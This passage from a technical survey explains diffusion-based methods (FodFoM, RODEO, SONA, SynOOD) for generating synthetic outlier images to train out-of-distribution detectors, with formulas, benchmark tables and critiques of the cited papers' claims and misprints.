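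FodFoM's blurring could leave a similar trace, a smooth patch in a sharp photograph. Light blurring might also leave a leopard recognisable, because a blurred object keeps its colours and rough outline. But the rest of the image is a real training photograph, with the right lighting and composition, which no prompt can guarantee.

A classifier learns from background images that the sea is not a ship, but it learns little about unfamiliar vessels because the images contain no unfamiliar objects. The captioned outliers have to cover that case.

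### An extra class for outliers

FodFoM does not use the energy-based loss that Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD share. It gives the classifier one more class, so that $C$ known classes become $C+1$, and trains with the usual cross-entropy:

$$-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C+1} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

For an outlier, the correct label $y$ is $C+1$, so the softmax output includes a probability for "none of these". Suppose an image has logits of 5 and 2 for two known classes. An ordinary classifier gives the first class a probability of 95%. With an extra class whose logit is 4, the first class gets 71% and the extra class 26%.

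FodFoM adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of matching images together and pushes those of other images apart. The trained classifier works with several existing detection scores, and *FodFoM* reports the best results at the time on several benchmarks.

A classifier with an extra class for outliers learns what the generated outliers look like, but real unknown objects may look quite different. This known drawback matters more when all the outliers come from one generator and share its style. *Dream-Box* gives the drawback as its reason for using the energy score instead of an extra class.

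### RODEO: finding nearby words

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) addresses a harder problem, detecting outliers under attack. An attacker changes every pixel slightly, by at most 8/255 of its range for small images, to make the detector mistake an outlier for a familiar image or the reverse. The usual defence is adversarial training, where the classifier learns from images altered by such an attack. For outlier detection, these training images must include outliers.

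Training outliers should be close to the ID data, as a small example shows. Suppose the data are one-dimensional, with ID data centered at 0 and real outliers at 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the training outliers are also centered at 3, the best boundary is at 1.5, and the detector misses 7% of the real outliers. If the training outliers are centered at 6, the boundary moves to 3 and the detector misses half. An attacker who can shift each point by 0.5 raises these figures to 16% and 69%. Mirzaei and colleagues prove a more general version of this for Gaussian data. They also show that training outliers from a single direction leave the opposite direction unprotected, so the outliers should also be varied.

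RODEO gets its words from two sources. The first is Word2Vec, an older language model that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. RODEO takes the 1,000 nearest neighbours of a class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and samples the more similar ones more often. The second is a list of 14 phrases that describe damage, such as "a photo of a broken X" or "a photo of X with a scratch". These phrases are meant for outliers that show the same kind of object as the ID images but differ in surface detail.

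RODEO uses a text filter to remove neighbours that mean nearly the same as the class name. It drops any word whose CLIP embedding is closer to that of the known class than the average distance between the embeddings of two ImageNet class names. Taken literally, this threshold is very strict, because two ImageNet names chosen at random are usually unrelated. RODEO would keep "nail" as an outlier for "screw" only if their embeddings were at least as far apart as those of a typical unrelated pair.

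In a newer approach, *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed a multimodal language model a typical photograph of each known class and asked it to name possible outliers. CLIP then compares each test image with the known and proposed names, without any training on outlier images.

The photographs kept the proposed names close to the known classes. This suited near-OOD detection but hurt far-OOD detection, so for the latter Xu and colleagues showed the model a generated picture of an outlier instead. With Food-101 as ID data, average FPR95 on far-OOD images was 2.2% with text-only proposals and 1.1% with the generated picture.

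### Starting from a real image

To make an outlier, RODEO adds noise to a real training image, and the diffusion model GLIDE then removes it while CLIP guides the result towards one of the selected descriptions. Sampling normally starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and counts down, but RODEO starts at a random step between 300 and 600. Under a common noise schedule, in which the image's amplitude falls like a quarter of a cosine wave, the image keeps 89% of its original amplitude at step 300 and 59% at step 600. Starting at a higher step changes the image more, so choosing the step at random adds variety.

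At each step, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ for the next, slightly cleaner image. RODEO moves the mean towards the description $c$:

$$\tilde\mu = \mu(x_t) + s\,\Sigma(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(E_I(x_t)\cdot E_T(c)\big)$$

$E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The gradient gives the pixel changes that would make the image match "nail" better under CLIP, and $s$ sets the size of those changes. Ordinary CLIP is trained only on clean images, so RODEO uses a version trained on noisy ones.

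The finished image may still show the known class, so RODEO, unlike Dream-OOD, checks it. It uses CLIP to measure the image's similarity to the original class name and discards the image if the similarity is above a threshold. The threshold is the average similarity between ImageNet photographs and the names of classes they do not belong to. If that average were 0.15, RODEO would discard an image with a similarity of 0.27 to "screw" and keep one with a similarity of 0.12.

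This test makes sense for nails but less sense for broken screws. A broken screw is still a screw, so CLIP will probably match its image well with the word "screw". A strict filter would remove many of the images that the damage phrases are meant to produce.

### Text alone, images alone, and both

The main experiments use one known class at a time. For CIFAR-10, Mirzaei and colleagues train ten detectors, each with one class as ID data and the other nine as outliers, and average the results. The table gives AUROC on unaltered test images, then under attack. Because the attacker reverses the ranking, AUROC under attack can fall far below 50%, the score for random guessing.

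| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Head scans | Covid-19 chest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 62.4 / 35.0 | 54.8 / 34.4 | 84.3 / 62.1 | 71.5 / 2.2 | 37.1 / 0.0 |
| Images only | 29.5 / 15.5 | 23.0 / 14.3 | 76.0 / 51.1 | 63.7 / 6.9 | 42.7 / 12.4 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 79.6 / 64.5 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 62.7 / 23.4 |
| RODEO | 87.4 / 70.2 | 79.6 / 61.3 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 79.6 / 58.3 |

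Training with outliers made from text alone works much worse than training with RODEO's. Across all nine datasets compared, it averages 60.1% on normal images and 22.8% under attack, while RODEO averages 84.0% and 65.6%. When Mirzaei and colleagues started their own pipeline from pure noise instead of a training image, the pictures looked very different from the ID data. They think this difference is why text alone fails.

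The comparison does not fully isolate that cause, because the text-only outliers in the table come from Stable Diffusion and RODEO's come from GLIDE. The outliers in the images-only row come from a diffusion model trained only on the ID images and stopped early. The row's AUROC of 29.5% means the detector usually ranks unfamiliar objects as more familiar than the known class, perhaps because many of these outliers still resembled that class.

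On CIFAR-10, the photographs in the ImageNet row beat the text-only outliers by 25 points and nearly equal RODEO, although nobody selected them for closeness in meaning to the ID data. On CIFAR-100, they do slightly better than RODEO under attack. An outlier's general appearance therefore seems to matter at least as much as its subject. RODEO's main advantage is on digits and medical scans, where ordinary photographs look nothing like the ID data but RODEO's redrawn scans still resemble real ones.

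The damage phrases are less successful for finding defects in industrial products, even though they seem well suited to that task. On unattacked images, RODEO reaches 61.5%, while PatchCore, a detector that uses features from a pretrained network, reaches 99.6%. Under attack, RODEO falls to 14.9% and PatchCore to 6.5%.

The comparison also includes Dream-OOD, which scores 58.2% and 24.7% on CIFAR-10, but a single known class is a poor test of it because its encoder learns by distinguishing between class names. With only one class, the encoder's loss is always zero.

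RODEO's scores are not comparable with those of the other systems either, because they come from tests with a single known class and because adversarial training lowers performance on unattacked images. With ordinary training, the same method reaches 93.1% on CIFAR-10 but falls to 0.0% under attack. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes are known and the outliers come from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD test, the adversarially trained detector reaches 75.6% on unattacked images and 37.8% under attack.

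### What a class name leaves to the generator

A prompt such as "a photo of a nail" specifies the subject but not the lighting, the distance, the position of the nail or the background, so these depend on the generator's tendencies. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* found that many models have a recognisable visual style. Some older models tend to produce images that look like artwork when the prompt gives little detail, and newer ones tend to centre the object in front of a blurred or plain background.

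*Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) reports that class names with several meanings led to images of the wrong object. When the goal is to generate outliers, this mistake could produce an image of a known class. For example, if the bird called a crane is one of the classifier's training classes, a prompt for the machine may produce the bird.

More detailed prompts reduce these problems but do not remove them. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a test similar to FodFoM's first step. The researchers had a model describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then generated new images from the descriptions. A network could separate the real images from the generated ones with very high confidence, even though the content matched. A detector trained on FodFoM's captioned outliers could therefore learn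 to recognise generated images instead of unfamiliar objects. FodFoM's background images make this shortcut less reliable, since they are outliers with no trace of the generator.

*Dream-Box* compares outliers generated from written prompts with outliers generated from class-name embeddings with added noise, using both to train object detectors. Its 20 prompts give a known object impossible features, such as being solid and liquid at once. The prompts gave an FPR95 of 59.4%, compared with 65.0% for the noisy embeddings. *Dream-Box* attributes the difference to the prompted objects staying closer to the real ones, whereas strong noise can make a dog disappear altogether. But neither kind of outlier improved on an ordinary detector with the energy score, which had an FPR95 of 56.9%, and VOS reached 47.8% without generating any images.

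*Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* gives the generator a real training image along with the class name, which corrected both the wrong objects and the wrong style. The paper's goal is to generate ordinary training images, which should show the named class. An outlier needs the style of the real image without its subject, so RODEO has to filter its results and SONA edits real images toward a new class name.

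## SONA: changing the object and keeping the background

SONA (Semantic Outlier generation via Nuisance Awareness) edits a real training photograph so that it shows a different object in similar surroundings. RODEO also starts from training photographs but guides the whole picture towards a new description, while SONA treats the object and its surroundings separately. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues introduced SONA in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). They developed it mainly for near-OOD detection, which the main Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD experiments do not cover. They call the content that decides an image's class "semantic" and everything else, such as background and lighting, "nuisance".

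### Why outliers made from noise can be too easy

Dream-OOD starts every picture from pure noise, so an outlier differs from the training images in its object, background, lighting and composition. A classifier can learn to separate the two groups by whichever difference is easiest, which may not be the object. This is good enough for far-OOD images, which also differ from the training data in many ways, but it can fail on near-OOD images, where the object may be the only difference.

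Yoon and colleagues give the example of a gazelle, which existing models easily tell from a bird but often confuse with a leopard because both animals appear in grassland. A deer is even harder to distinguish from a gazelle, since it has a similar build and differs in details such as the antlers.

Other research supports this diagnosis. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced a test set with new classes but images that otherwise differ little from ImageNet's. Much of the apparent progress in detection methods disappeared on it, because many of them respond more to changes in appearance than in class. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) likewise attributes near-OOD failures to a tendency to focus on simple, easily learned regions.

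The most direct evidence comes from ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. Compared with an ordinary classifier using the energy score, training on Dream-OOD's outliers raises far-OOD AUROC from 90.9% to 92.3% but lowers AUROC on near-OOD detection, the harder task, from 82.5% to 80.6%.

### Adding noise up to a random step

SONA makes one outlier from each training photograph, using Stable Diffusion v2:

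1. Encode the photograph as a latent.
2. Choose a random step between 1 and 50, and add the amount of noise that belongs to that step.
3. Remove the noise step by step, guided by the photograph's own label and by the name of an unknown class.
4. Decode the result into a picture.

Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced this way of editing, which RODEO also uses, and found that more noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the original. Under Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the amplitudes are roughly as follows:

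| Step, out of 50 | Original latent | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 32% |
| 25 | 53% | 85% |
| 35 | 29% | 96% |
| 45 | 12% | 99% |

If the noise stops at step 5, the latent still contains nearly all of the original picture. The few denoising steps then turn a photograph of a barn back into a barn, even if the new label is "airliner", and training penalises the classifier for recognising the barn. If the noise stops at step 45, so little of the original is left that the model generates a new scene around the airliner, and the outlier is nearly as easy to detect as one made from pure noise.

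Yoon and colleagues argue that partial noise damages semantic content more than nuisance content, because Gaussian noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies. This argument is only partly convincing. Natural images have most of their energy in large shapes, so noise obscures fine detail first. That helps erase a deer's antlers, but a barn that fills half the picture is as coarse as the field around it and should survive about as long.

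### Semantic and nuisance masks

SONA therefore needs a way to tell the object from its surroundings. Inpainting methods repaint a marked region, but SONA derives its regions from the diffusion model's own noise predictions. For a noisy latent $z_t$ and a label $c$, it computes

$$\psi(z_t, c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

This is the difference between the predictions with and without the label, the same quantity that classifier-free guidance exaggerates. Where the label "barn" changes the prediction a lot, the latent probably holds something specific to barns. Where it changes almost nothing, the content would fit many other labels equally well. The two masks are

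$$M_S(z_t, c) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\psi| \text{ is among the largest values}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$M_N(z_t, c) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\psi| \text{ is among the smallest values}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$M_S$ is the semantic mask and $M_N$ the nuisance mask. SONA recomputes both at every denoising step.

The idea comes from *SEGA* (2023), which describes an image-editing method that adds and subtracts such differences. Subtracting "male" from a portrait of a king and adding "female" produces a queen. The largest 1% to 5% of the values were enough to make the desired change.

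Yoon and colleagues cite that range for their own masks, but they set the threshold $\lambda$ to 0.2. If $\lambda$ is the share of values in each mask, the reading that keeps the two masks separate, then each mask covers a fifth of the latent and the remaining three fifths belong to neither. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, the latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, so each mask contains about 3,280.

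The masks select individual numbers in the latent, which need not form a connected area or follow the outline of an object. If the model associates barns with fields, part of the field can end up in the semantic mask.

### From a barn to an airliner

At each step, SONA replaces the ordinary noise prediction with

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,(\Delta_{\text{ID}} + \Delta_{\text{N}} + \Delta_{\text{OOD}})$$

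where $s = 10$ sets the strength. With $\odot$ for multiplication value by value, the three terms are

$$\Delta_{\text{ID}} = -M_S(z_t, c_{\text{ID}}) \odot \psi(z_t, c_{\text{ID}})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{N}} = M_N(z_t, c_{\text{ID}}) \odot \psi(z_t, c_{\text{ID}})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{OOD}} = M_S(z_t, c_{\text{OOD}}) \odot \big(1 - M_N(z_t, c_{\text{ID}})\big) \odot \psi(z_t, c_{\text{OOD}})$$

The first term removes the known object by pushing away from its label. The second keeps the surroundings by pushing towards the original label where that label matters least. The third adds the new object, except where the nuisance mask protects the image.

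Yoon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a barn and the new label "airliner". They add noise up to step 35 and then denoise. Early on, the semantic mask for "barn" covers much of the building, and by the end most of that content is gone. The mask for "airliner" extends somewhat beyond the building, so SONA removes the part that overlaps the surroundings.

A made-up latent with ten values shows the arithmetic. With $\lambda = 0.2$, each mask contains two values. The table lists the four that receive any guidance:

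| Part of the picture | $\psi$ for barn | $\psi$ for airliner | $\Delta_{\text{ID}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{N}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{OOD}}$ | Sum × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn wall | 0.050 | 0.030 | −0.050 | 0 | 0.030 | −0.20 |
| Barn roof | −0.040 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Sky | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Field | −0.002 | 0.005 | 0 | −0.002 | 0 | −0.02 |

The sky responds to "airliner" more strongly than any other part of the image. Without the filter, the guidance there would be 0.36 instead of 0.01, and the sky would change along with the barn.

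The example also shows how weak the second term is. According to *SEGA*, the values of $\psi$ roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. In a Gaussian, the smallest fifth of the values in absolute value are typically only about a twelfth the size of the largest fifth. Most of the protection for the surroundings must therefore come from the partly preserved latent and the filter, which makes the measured benefit of $\Delta_{\text{N}}$ surprising.

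### Training on an image and its edited version

The classifier's loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the training photographs. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$ rewards uniform predictions on the outliers, as in the original outlier exposure of Hendrycks and colleagues. The SONA paper's formula for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$ lacks the logarithm, which is presumably a misprint. As printed, the formula is the negative average of $C$ probabilities that always sum to 1, so it would equal $-1/C$ for every image and have no effect on training.

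SONA uses the energy score at test time. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$ controls this score only indirectly, because a uniform prediction requires the logits to be equal but doesn't determine their overall level. Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD share a loss that acts on the energy directly.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$ is new in this setting and relies on having pairs of images. It penalises the mutual information between the features $u$ of a photograph and the features $v$ of its edited version:

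$$I(u; v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(u, v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}\right]$$

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. Computing it requires the probability densities, which are unknown for network features. SONA instead minimises an estimate of an upper bound from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matching pairs}}\big[\log q(v \mid u)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all combinations}}\big[\log q(v \mid u)\big]$$

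Here $q$ is a model that learns to predict $v$ from $u$. Suppose there are two photographs, and $\log q$ is −1 when a photograph is paired with its own edited version and −3 when it is paired with the other's. The first average is −1, the second is (−1 − 1 − 3 − 3)/4 = −2, and the estimate is 1. If the features carried no information about which images belong together, all four values would be equal and the estimate would be 0. Cheng and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound when $q$ is the true conditional distribution. With a learned $q$, whether the bound is guaranteed depends on how well $q$ fits that distribution.

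The penalty makes sense because the two images mainly share their surroundings. In the main experiments, SONA picks the new label at random, so knowing that a photograph showed a barn doesn't help predict the object that replaced it. If the edit removes the barn completely, only the surroundings connect the two images, and the network can lower the penalty by leaving them out of its features. If traces of the barn remain, the penalty also acts on features that the classifier needs to recognise barns. Accuracy on the known classes is 86.64% with SONA and 86.37% with an ordinary classifier, which suggests that this does little harm.

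### Near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet-200

ImageNet-200 comes from *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests many detection methods under the same conditions. The real outliers for ImageNet-200 are photographs from the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes, and the OOD test sets contain none of the 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues divide the test sets into near and far by how difficult they are for detectors, because similarity of meaning is hard to define for such varied classes.

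Yoon and colleagues train a ResNet-18 on the 200 classes and average the results over five runs. All figures in the table except those in the last row are AUROC. The ordinary classifier uses the largest softmax probability as its score. OpenImage-O is a varied set of photographs without ImageNet-1K objects.

| Test set | Ordinary classifier | Real outliers | Dream-OOD | SONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
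| SSB-hard | 80.38 | 82.34 | 75.89 | 87.01 |
| NINCO | 86.29 | 87.35 | 85.36 | 89.76 |
| **Near-OOD average** | 83.34 | 84.84 | 80.62 | 88.38 |
| iNaturalist | 92.80 | 90.30 | 92.58 | 95.93 |
| Textures | 88.36 | 87.76 | 92.64 | 95.41 |
| OpenImage-O | 89.24 | 89.01 | 91.65 | 96.28 |
| **Far-OOD average** | 90.13 | 89.02 | 92.29 | 95.87 |
| **ID accuracy** | 86.37 | 85.82 | 85.79 | 86.64 |

On near-OOD images, SONA is 7.8 points ahead of Dream-OOD and 3.5 ahead of real outliers. Yoon and colleagues emphasise its improvement of about 6 points over VOS, the best of the other synthetic methods at 82.51%. These differences are large compared with the spread of about 0.2 points between SONA's runs.

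On far-OOD images, SONA leads Dream-OOD by 3.6 points and real outliers by 6.9. NPOS comes closest, at 94.49%, and does better than SONA on textures. Real outliers help with near-OOD detection but slightly hurt far-OOD detection, while SONA's outliers improve both. Zhang and colleagues observed across their benchmark that outlier data helps mainly when it resembles the test images.

Yoon and colleagues also write that SONA greatly reduces the gap between far-OOD and near-OOD performance. This is true compared with Dream-OOD, whose gap is 11.7 points to SONA's 7.5, but the gap is smaller for the ordinary classifier (6.8) and with real outliers (4.2).

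SONA also leads on the full ImageNet-1K, reaching 85.3% on near-OOD images, compared with 82.7% for real outliers and 77.0% for Dream-OOD. Its advantage is smaller on other data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, SONA's near-OOD AUROC is 84.1%, only 0.3 points above a method that mixes real outliers into the training images. In a test on unfamiliar bird species, Yoon and colleagues report gains of 2.5 to 3.7 points over the best of three detectors trained without outliers.

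### What each guidance term contributes

Yoon and colleagues compare the full method with versions that lack some guidance terms. "Global guidance" applies the guidance to the whole latent without masks.

| Guidance | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Global guidance | 82.85 | 91.19 |
| Remove the known object | 83.74 | 93.42 |
| Remove it and add the new object, unfiltered | 82.57 | 93.89 |
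| Remove it and add the new object, filtered | 84.56 | 94.21 |
| All three terms | 88.38 | 95.87 |

Editing a real photograph is not enough by itself. Global guidance gives almost the same result as an ordinary classifier with the energy score, which reaches 82.5% and 90.9%. Adding the new object without the filter also changes the surroundings, which lowers near-OOD performance, as expected from the diagnosis.

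The largest gain, 3.8 points on near-OOD images, comes from the term that keeps the background. This also fits the diagnosis, but such a large gain is hard to explain when the term is so weak. Its effect may build up over many denoising steps. Testing a version with only the first and second terms would help explain the gain, but the comparison does not include one.

The four existing image-editing methods that Yoon and colleagues tried, including SEGA, also do worse than SONA, reaching between 82.7% and 84.1% on near-OOD images. Editing methods are meant to replace the object cleanly, while SONA is designed to allow imperfect replacements and to vary how much of the original remains.

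The masks also make the choice of stopping step less important. With global guidance, performance depends on the step and is best at 25. With SONA, choosing the step at random works better than any fixed step tested, probably because it mixes outliers of different difficulty.

A drawback of random steps is that one outlier in five stops at step 10 or earlier, where the latent keeps at least 87% of its original amplitude. SONA does not check whether the finished picture still shows the known class. When Yoon and colleagues used SONA images as an OOD test set, four existing detectors had AUROCs of only 66% to 72%. The images are clearly close to the training data, but some may be so close that a detector would be right to accept them.

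### The choice of new labels

In Du and colleagues' experiments, prompts with other class names gave weaker outliers than any alternative. SONA uses the same kind of label and gets good results, which suggests that the problem was starting from noise and not the names themselves. Yoon and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the new label:

| New labels | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
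| Other ImageNet classes, close to the known ones | 88.38 | 94.60 |
| Other ImageNet classes, far from the known ones | 87.31 | 94.47 |
| Other ImageNet classes, at random | 88.38 | 95.87 |
| Texts from LAION, a large web collection | 87.33 | 94.65 |

The differences are small. Close labels help a little with near-OOD images, but random labels do equally well there and do best on far-OOD images. The LAION result matters most in practice, because a user with a specialised dataset may not have a list of 800 related classes. Even the worst choice scores well above real outliers on both measures.

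### How much comes from the images and how much from the loss

Since SONA changes both the images and the loss, its lead over Dream-OOD does not show which of them is responsible. A comparison of three losses on ImageNet-200 separates the two:

| Training | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only, no outliers | 82.5 | 90.86 |
| With SONA images and the outlier-exposure loss | 87.19 | 94.52 |
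| With the mutual-information term as well | 88.38 | 95.87 |

Training on SONA's images with the standard loss accounts for 4.7 of the 5.9 points gained on near-OOD detection (80%) and 3.7 of the 5.0 points gained on far-OOD detection (73%). The mutual-information term adds the remaining 1.2 and 1.4 points. Even without that term, SONA's images beat real outliers by 2.4 points on near-OOD data and 5.5 points on far-OOD data when both are used with the same basic training method.

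The results for global guidance support the same conclusion. The matching final figures suggest that those experiments used the full loss. If so, the loss barely helped when the images were poorly edited. Nobody has trained a classifier on Dream-OOD's images with SONA's outlier-exposure loss, so it is unknown exactly how much of SONA's lead over Dream-OOD comes from the images.

### Known objects in unfamiliar styles

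If SONA teaches a detector to ignore surroundings and style, the detector should still accept a known object when only its appearance changes. Yoon and colleagues tested this by adding corrupted photographs, artistic renderings and newly collected photographs of the 200 known classes to the ID test data:

| Method | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, with style changes | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, with style changes |
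|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 83.34 | 54.35 | 90.13 | 66.11 |
| SONA | 88.38 | 58.22 | 95.87 | 70.69 |

SONA keeps its lead, but it loses 30 points on near-OOD detection, about as much as the ordinary classifier does. Part of the drop comes from the classifier, which labels only about 44% of this mixed ID data correctly. The training data may also contribute. SONA's outliers show unfamiliar objects in familiar surroundings, so the detector learns that a familiar background does not make an image ID. But training includes no examples of known objects in unfamiliar styles, so it does little to teach the detector that such images are still ID.

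## SynOOD and SyncOOD: repainting part of a real image

Inpainting regenerates one region of an image and keeps the rest. Like SONA, it can replace an object without changing the scene around it, but the user or another program must supply a mask that marks the region.

SyncOOD uses inpainting to put unfamiliar objects into training scenes for object detectors. SynOOD instead fine-tunes CLIP, and its mask covers the whole image.

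### How inpainting holds the scene fixed

A mask is a grid with a 1 wherever the model should paint and a 0 everywhere else. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion receives this mask and the visible part of the photograph along with the noisy latent and the prompt, so it can fit the new object to its surroundings. When De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) painted objects into road scenes in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, a bird came out much smaller than a garbage bin painted in the same region, and objects in night scenes had night-time lighting.

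The rest of the scene does not survive perfectly, because the model also makes slight changes outside the new object, for example to lane markings. De Jorge and colleagues therefore blend the repainted image $\tilde{x}$ with the original $x$:

$$x_{\text{final}} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\tilde{x}$$

Here $m$ is a mask in the shape of the new object, with a blurred edge. It is 1 inside the object, where the new pixels are kept, and 0 far from it, where the original pixels are restored. If a pixel near the edge has brightness 100 in the original image and 60 in the repainted one, $m = 0.25$ gives $0.25 \times 60 + 0.75 \times 100 = 90$.

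Researchers usually added unknown objects to road scenes by cutting them out of other photographs and pasting them in. Training with inpainted objects instead often worked better. With one detection method, it lowered the false positive rate on small lost objects from 8.7% to 3.3%. With another method, however, it raised the rate on a set of web photographs from 18.1% to 46.8%.

In their synthetic test sets, De Jorge and colleagues painted in familiar objects, such as cars, as well as unfamiliar ones, so a model could not succeed just by telling generated objects from real ones.

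### SynOOD: prompts taken from the background

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe SynOOD, which turns a training photograph into an outlier in four steps:

1. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, lists what else is in the photograph besides the main object. For a panda, it might answer "bamboo", "tourist", "leaf" and "railing".
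2. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2 adds noise to the photograph and removes it again, with these words as the prompt.
3. A ResNet-50 classifier computes the energy of the result, and the gradient of a loss based on this energy changes the noise.
4. SynOOD generates the image again from the new noise. It goes through this loop three times.

The mask is all ones, so the whole picture is marked for repainting, and the background is preserved only by what remains of the original in the noisy latent. In this respect SynOOD resembles SONA and RODEO more than ordinary inpainting. Li and colleagues set the strength to 0.6, so denoising starts 60% of the way up the noise schedule. At that point in Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, the original latent is at about 40% of its amplitude and the noise is at 92% of full strength.

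The prompt moves the picture away from the known class by making the background its subject. In one example, an hourglass against a blue background becomes a blue sky with clouds and vines. In another, lipsticks become flowers in the same setting. In a third, a cheeseburger becomes separate pieces, which may still count as a cheeseburger.

LLaVA leaves out the main object, but Li and colleagues don't describe any check against the other 999 ImageNet classes. Some of those classes are backgrounds, such as "lakeside" and "seashore", so a contextual prompt could produce an image of a different known class.

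### What the energy gradient does

The loss that adjusts the noise is

$$\mathcal{L}^{O} = m_{\text{out}} - \tau\log\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{g_i(x)/\tau}$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$, $\tau$ is a temperature, and $m_{\text{out}}$ is an energy threshold for outliers. Each update subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the starting noise $\epsilon$.

Computing the exact gradient requires working backwards through every denoising step. SynOOD instead uses a shortcut called Skip Gradient, which replaces the effect of those steps with a constant. The shortcut assumes that changing the starting noise in some direction changes the finished latent in roughly the same direction.

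The loss does not ensure that the generated images lie near the boundary between ID and OOD, although Li and colleagues describe them that way. The threshold $m_{\text{out}}$ is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient and has no effect on the images. Only the step size and the limit of three rounds control how far the noise moves, and the procedure does not stop when an image reaches a boundary.

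The sign is also puzzling. With the energy $E(x) = -\tau\log\sum_i e^{g_i(x)/\tau}$, the loss equals $m_{\text{out}} + E(x)$, so reducing it lowers the energy. ID images usually have low energy, so the printed update would make the picture look more like a known class. But in the description, bamboo and railings gradually replace the panda. A misprint is the most likely explanation, since the original energy-based training penalises outliers according to $m_{\text{out}} - E(x)$.

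GOOD, by contrast, applies its gradients during denoising and leaves the starting noise alone.

### Fine-tuning CLIP with negative labels

CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the names of the known classes. This leaves no answer for an unfamiliar object, so NegLabel, a method that Xue Jiang and others published in 2024, adds negative labels. These are words from the WordNet dictionary that lie outside the known classes. The score is

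$$S(x) = \frac{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y})}{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}) + \text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}^-)}$$

where $\text{sim}$ adds up the image's CLIP similarities to the known names $\mathcal{Y}$ or to the negative labels $\mathcal{Y}^-$. If the sums are 3 and 2, the score is 0.6. If training changes them to 2 and 3, it falls to 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would now reject the image.

Li and colleagues argue that CLIP tends to match difficult outliers with known names because they look so similar to ID images. SynOOD tries to strengthen their connection to the negative labels instead. CLIP first assigns a negative label to each synthetic image, and two rounds of training follow:

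- **Image side.** CLIP's image encoder stays fixed, but a new layer after it learns to move synthetic images towards their negative labels and real images towards their class names.
- **Text side.** The vectors of the assigned negative labels, about 5,500 of 11,000, move towards the synthetic images. The other half stay fixed.

The quality of the outliers matters here because CLIP gives every synthetic image a negative label, whatever it shows. If a panda is still visible after the repainting, training will teach CLIP to associate that panda with a word such as "bamboo".

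### SynOOD's results on ImageNet-1K

The main test uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data and the four far-OOD sets commonly used in this literature. CSP and AdaNeg are other recent methods that use CLIP. All columns except the last give FPR95.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 | 94.21 |
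| CSP | 1.54 | 13.66 | 29.32 | 25.52 | 17.51 | 95.76 |
| AdaNeg | 0.59 | 9.50 | 34.34 | 31.27 | 18.92 | 96.66 |
| SynOOD | 1.57 | 20.46 | 12.12 | 22.94 | 14.27 | 97.01 |

Li and colleagues report that SynOOD raises AUROC by 2.80 points and lowers FPR95 by 11.13 points compared with NegLabel, the method it builds on. Against the best rival on each measure, its AUROC is 0.35 points higher than AdaNeg's and its FPR95 is 3.24 points lower than CSP's.

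Places and Textures account for 99% of the FPR95 improvement over NegLabel. SUN hardly changes, which is odd because SUN and Places are both collections of scenes, and background-heavy outliers should help with both.

The images are meant to help most with near-OOD detection, but the gains there are small:

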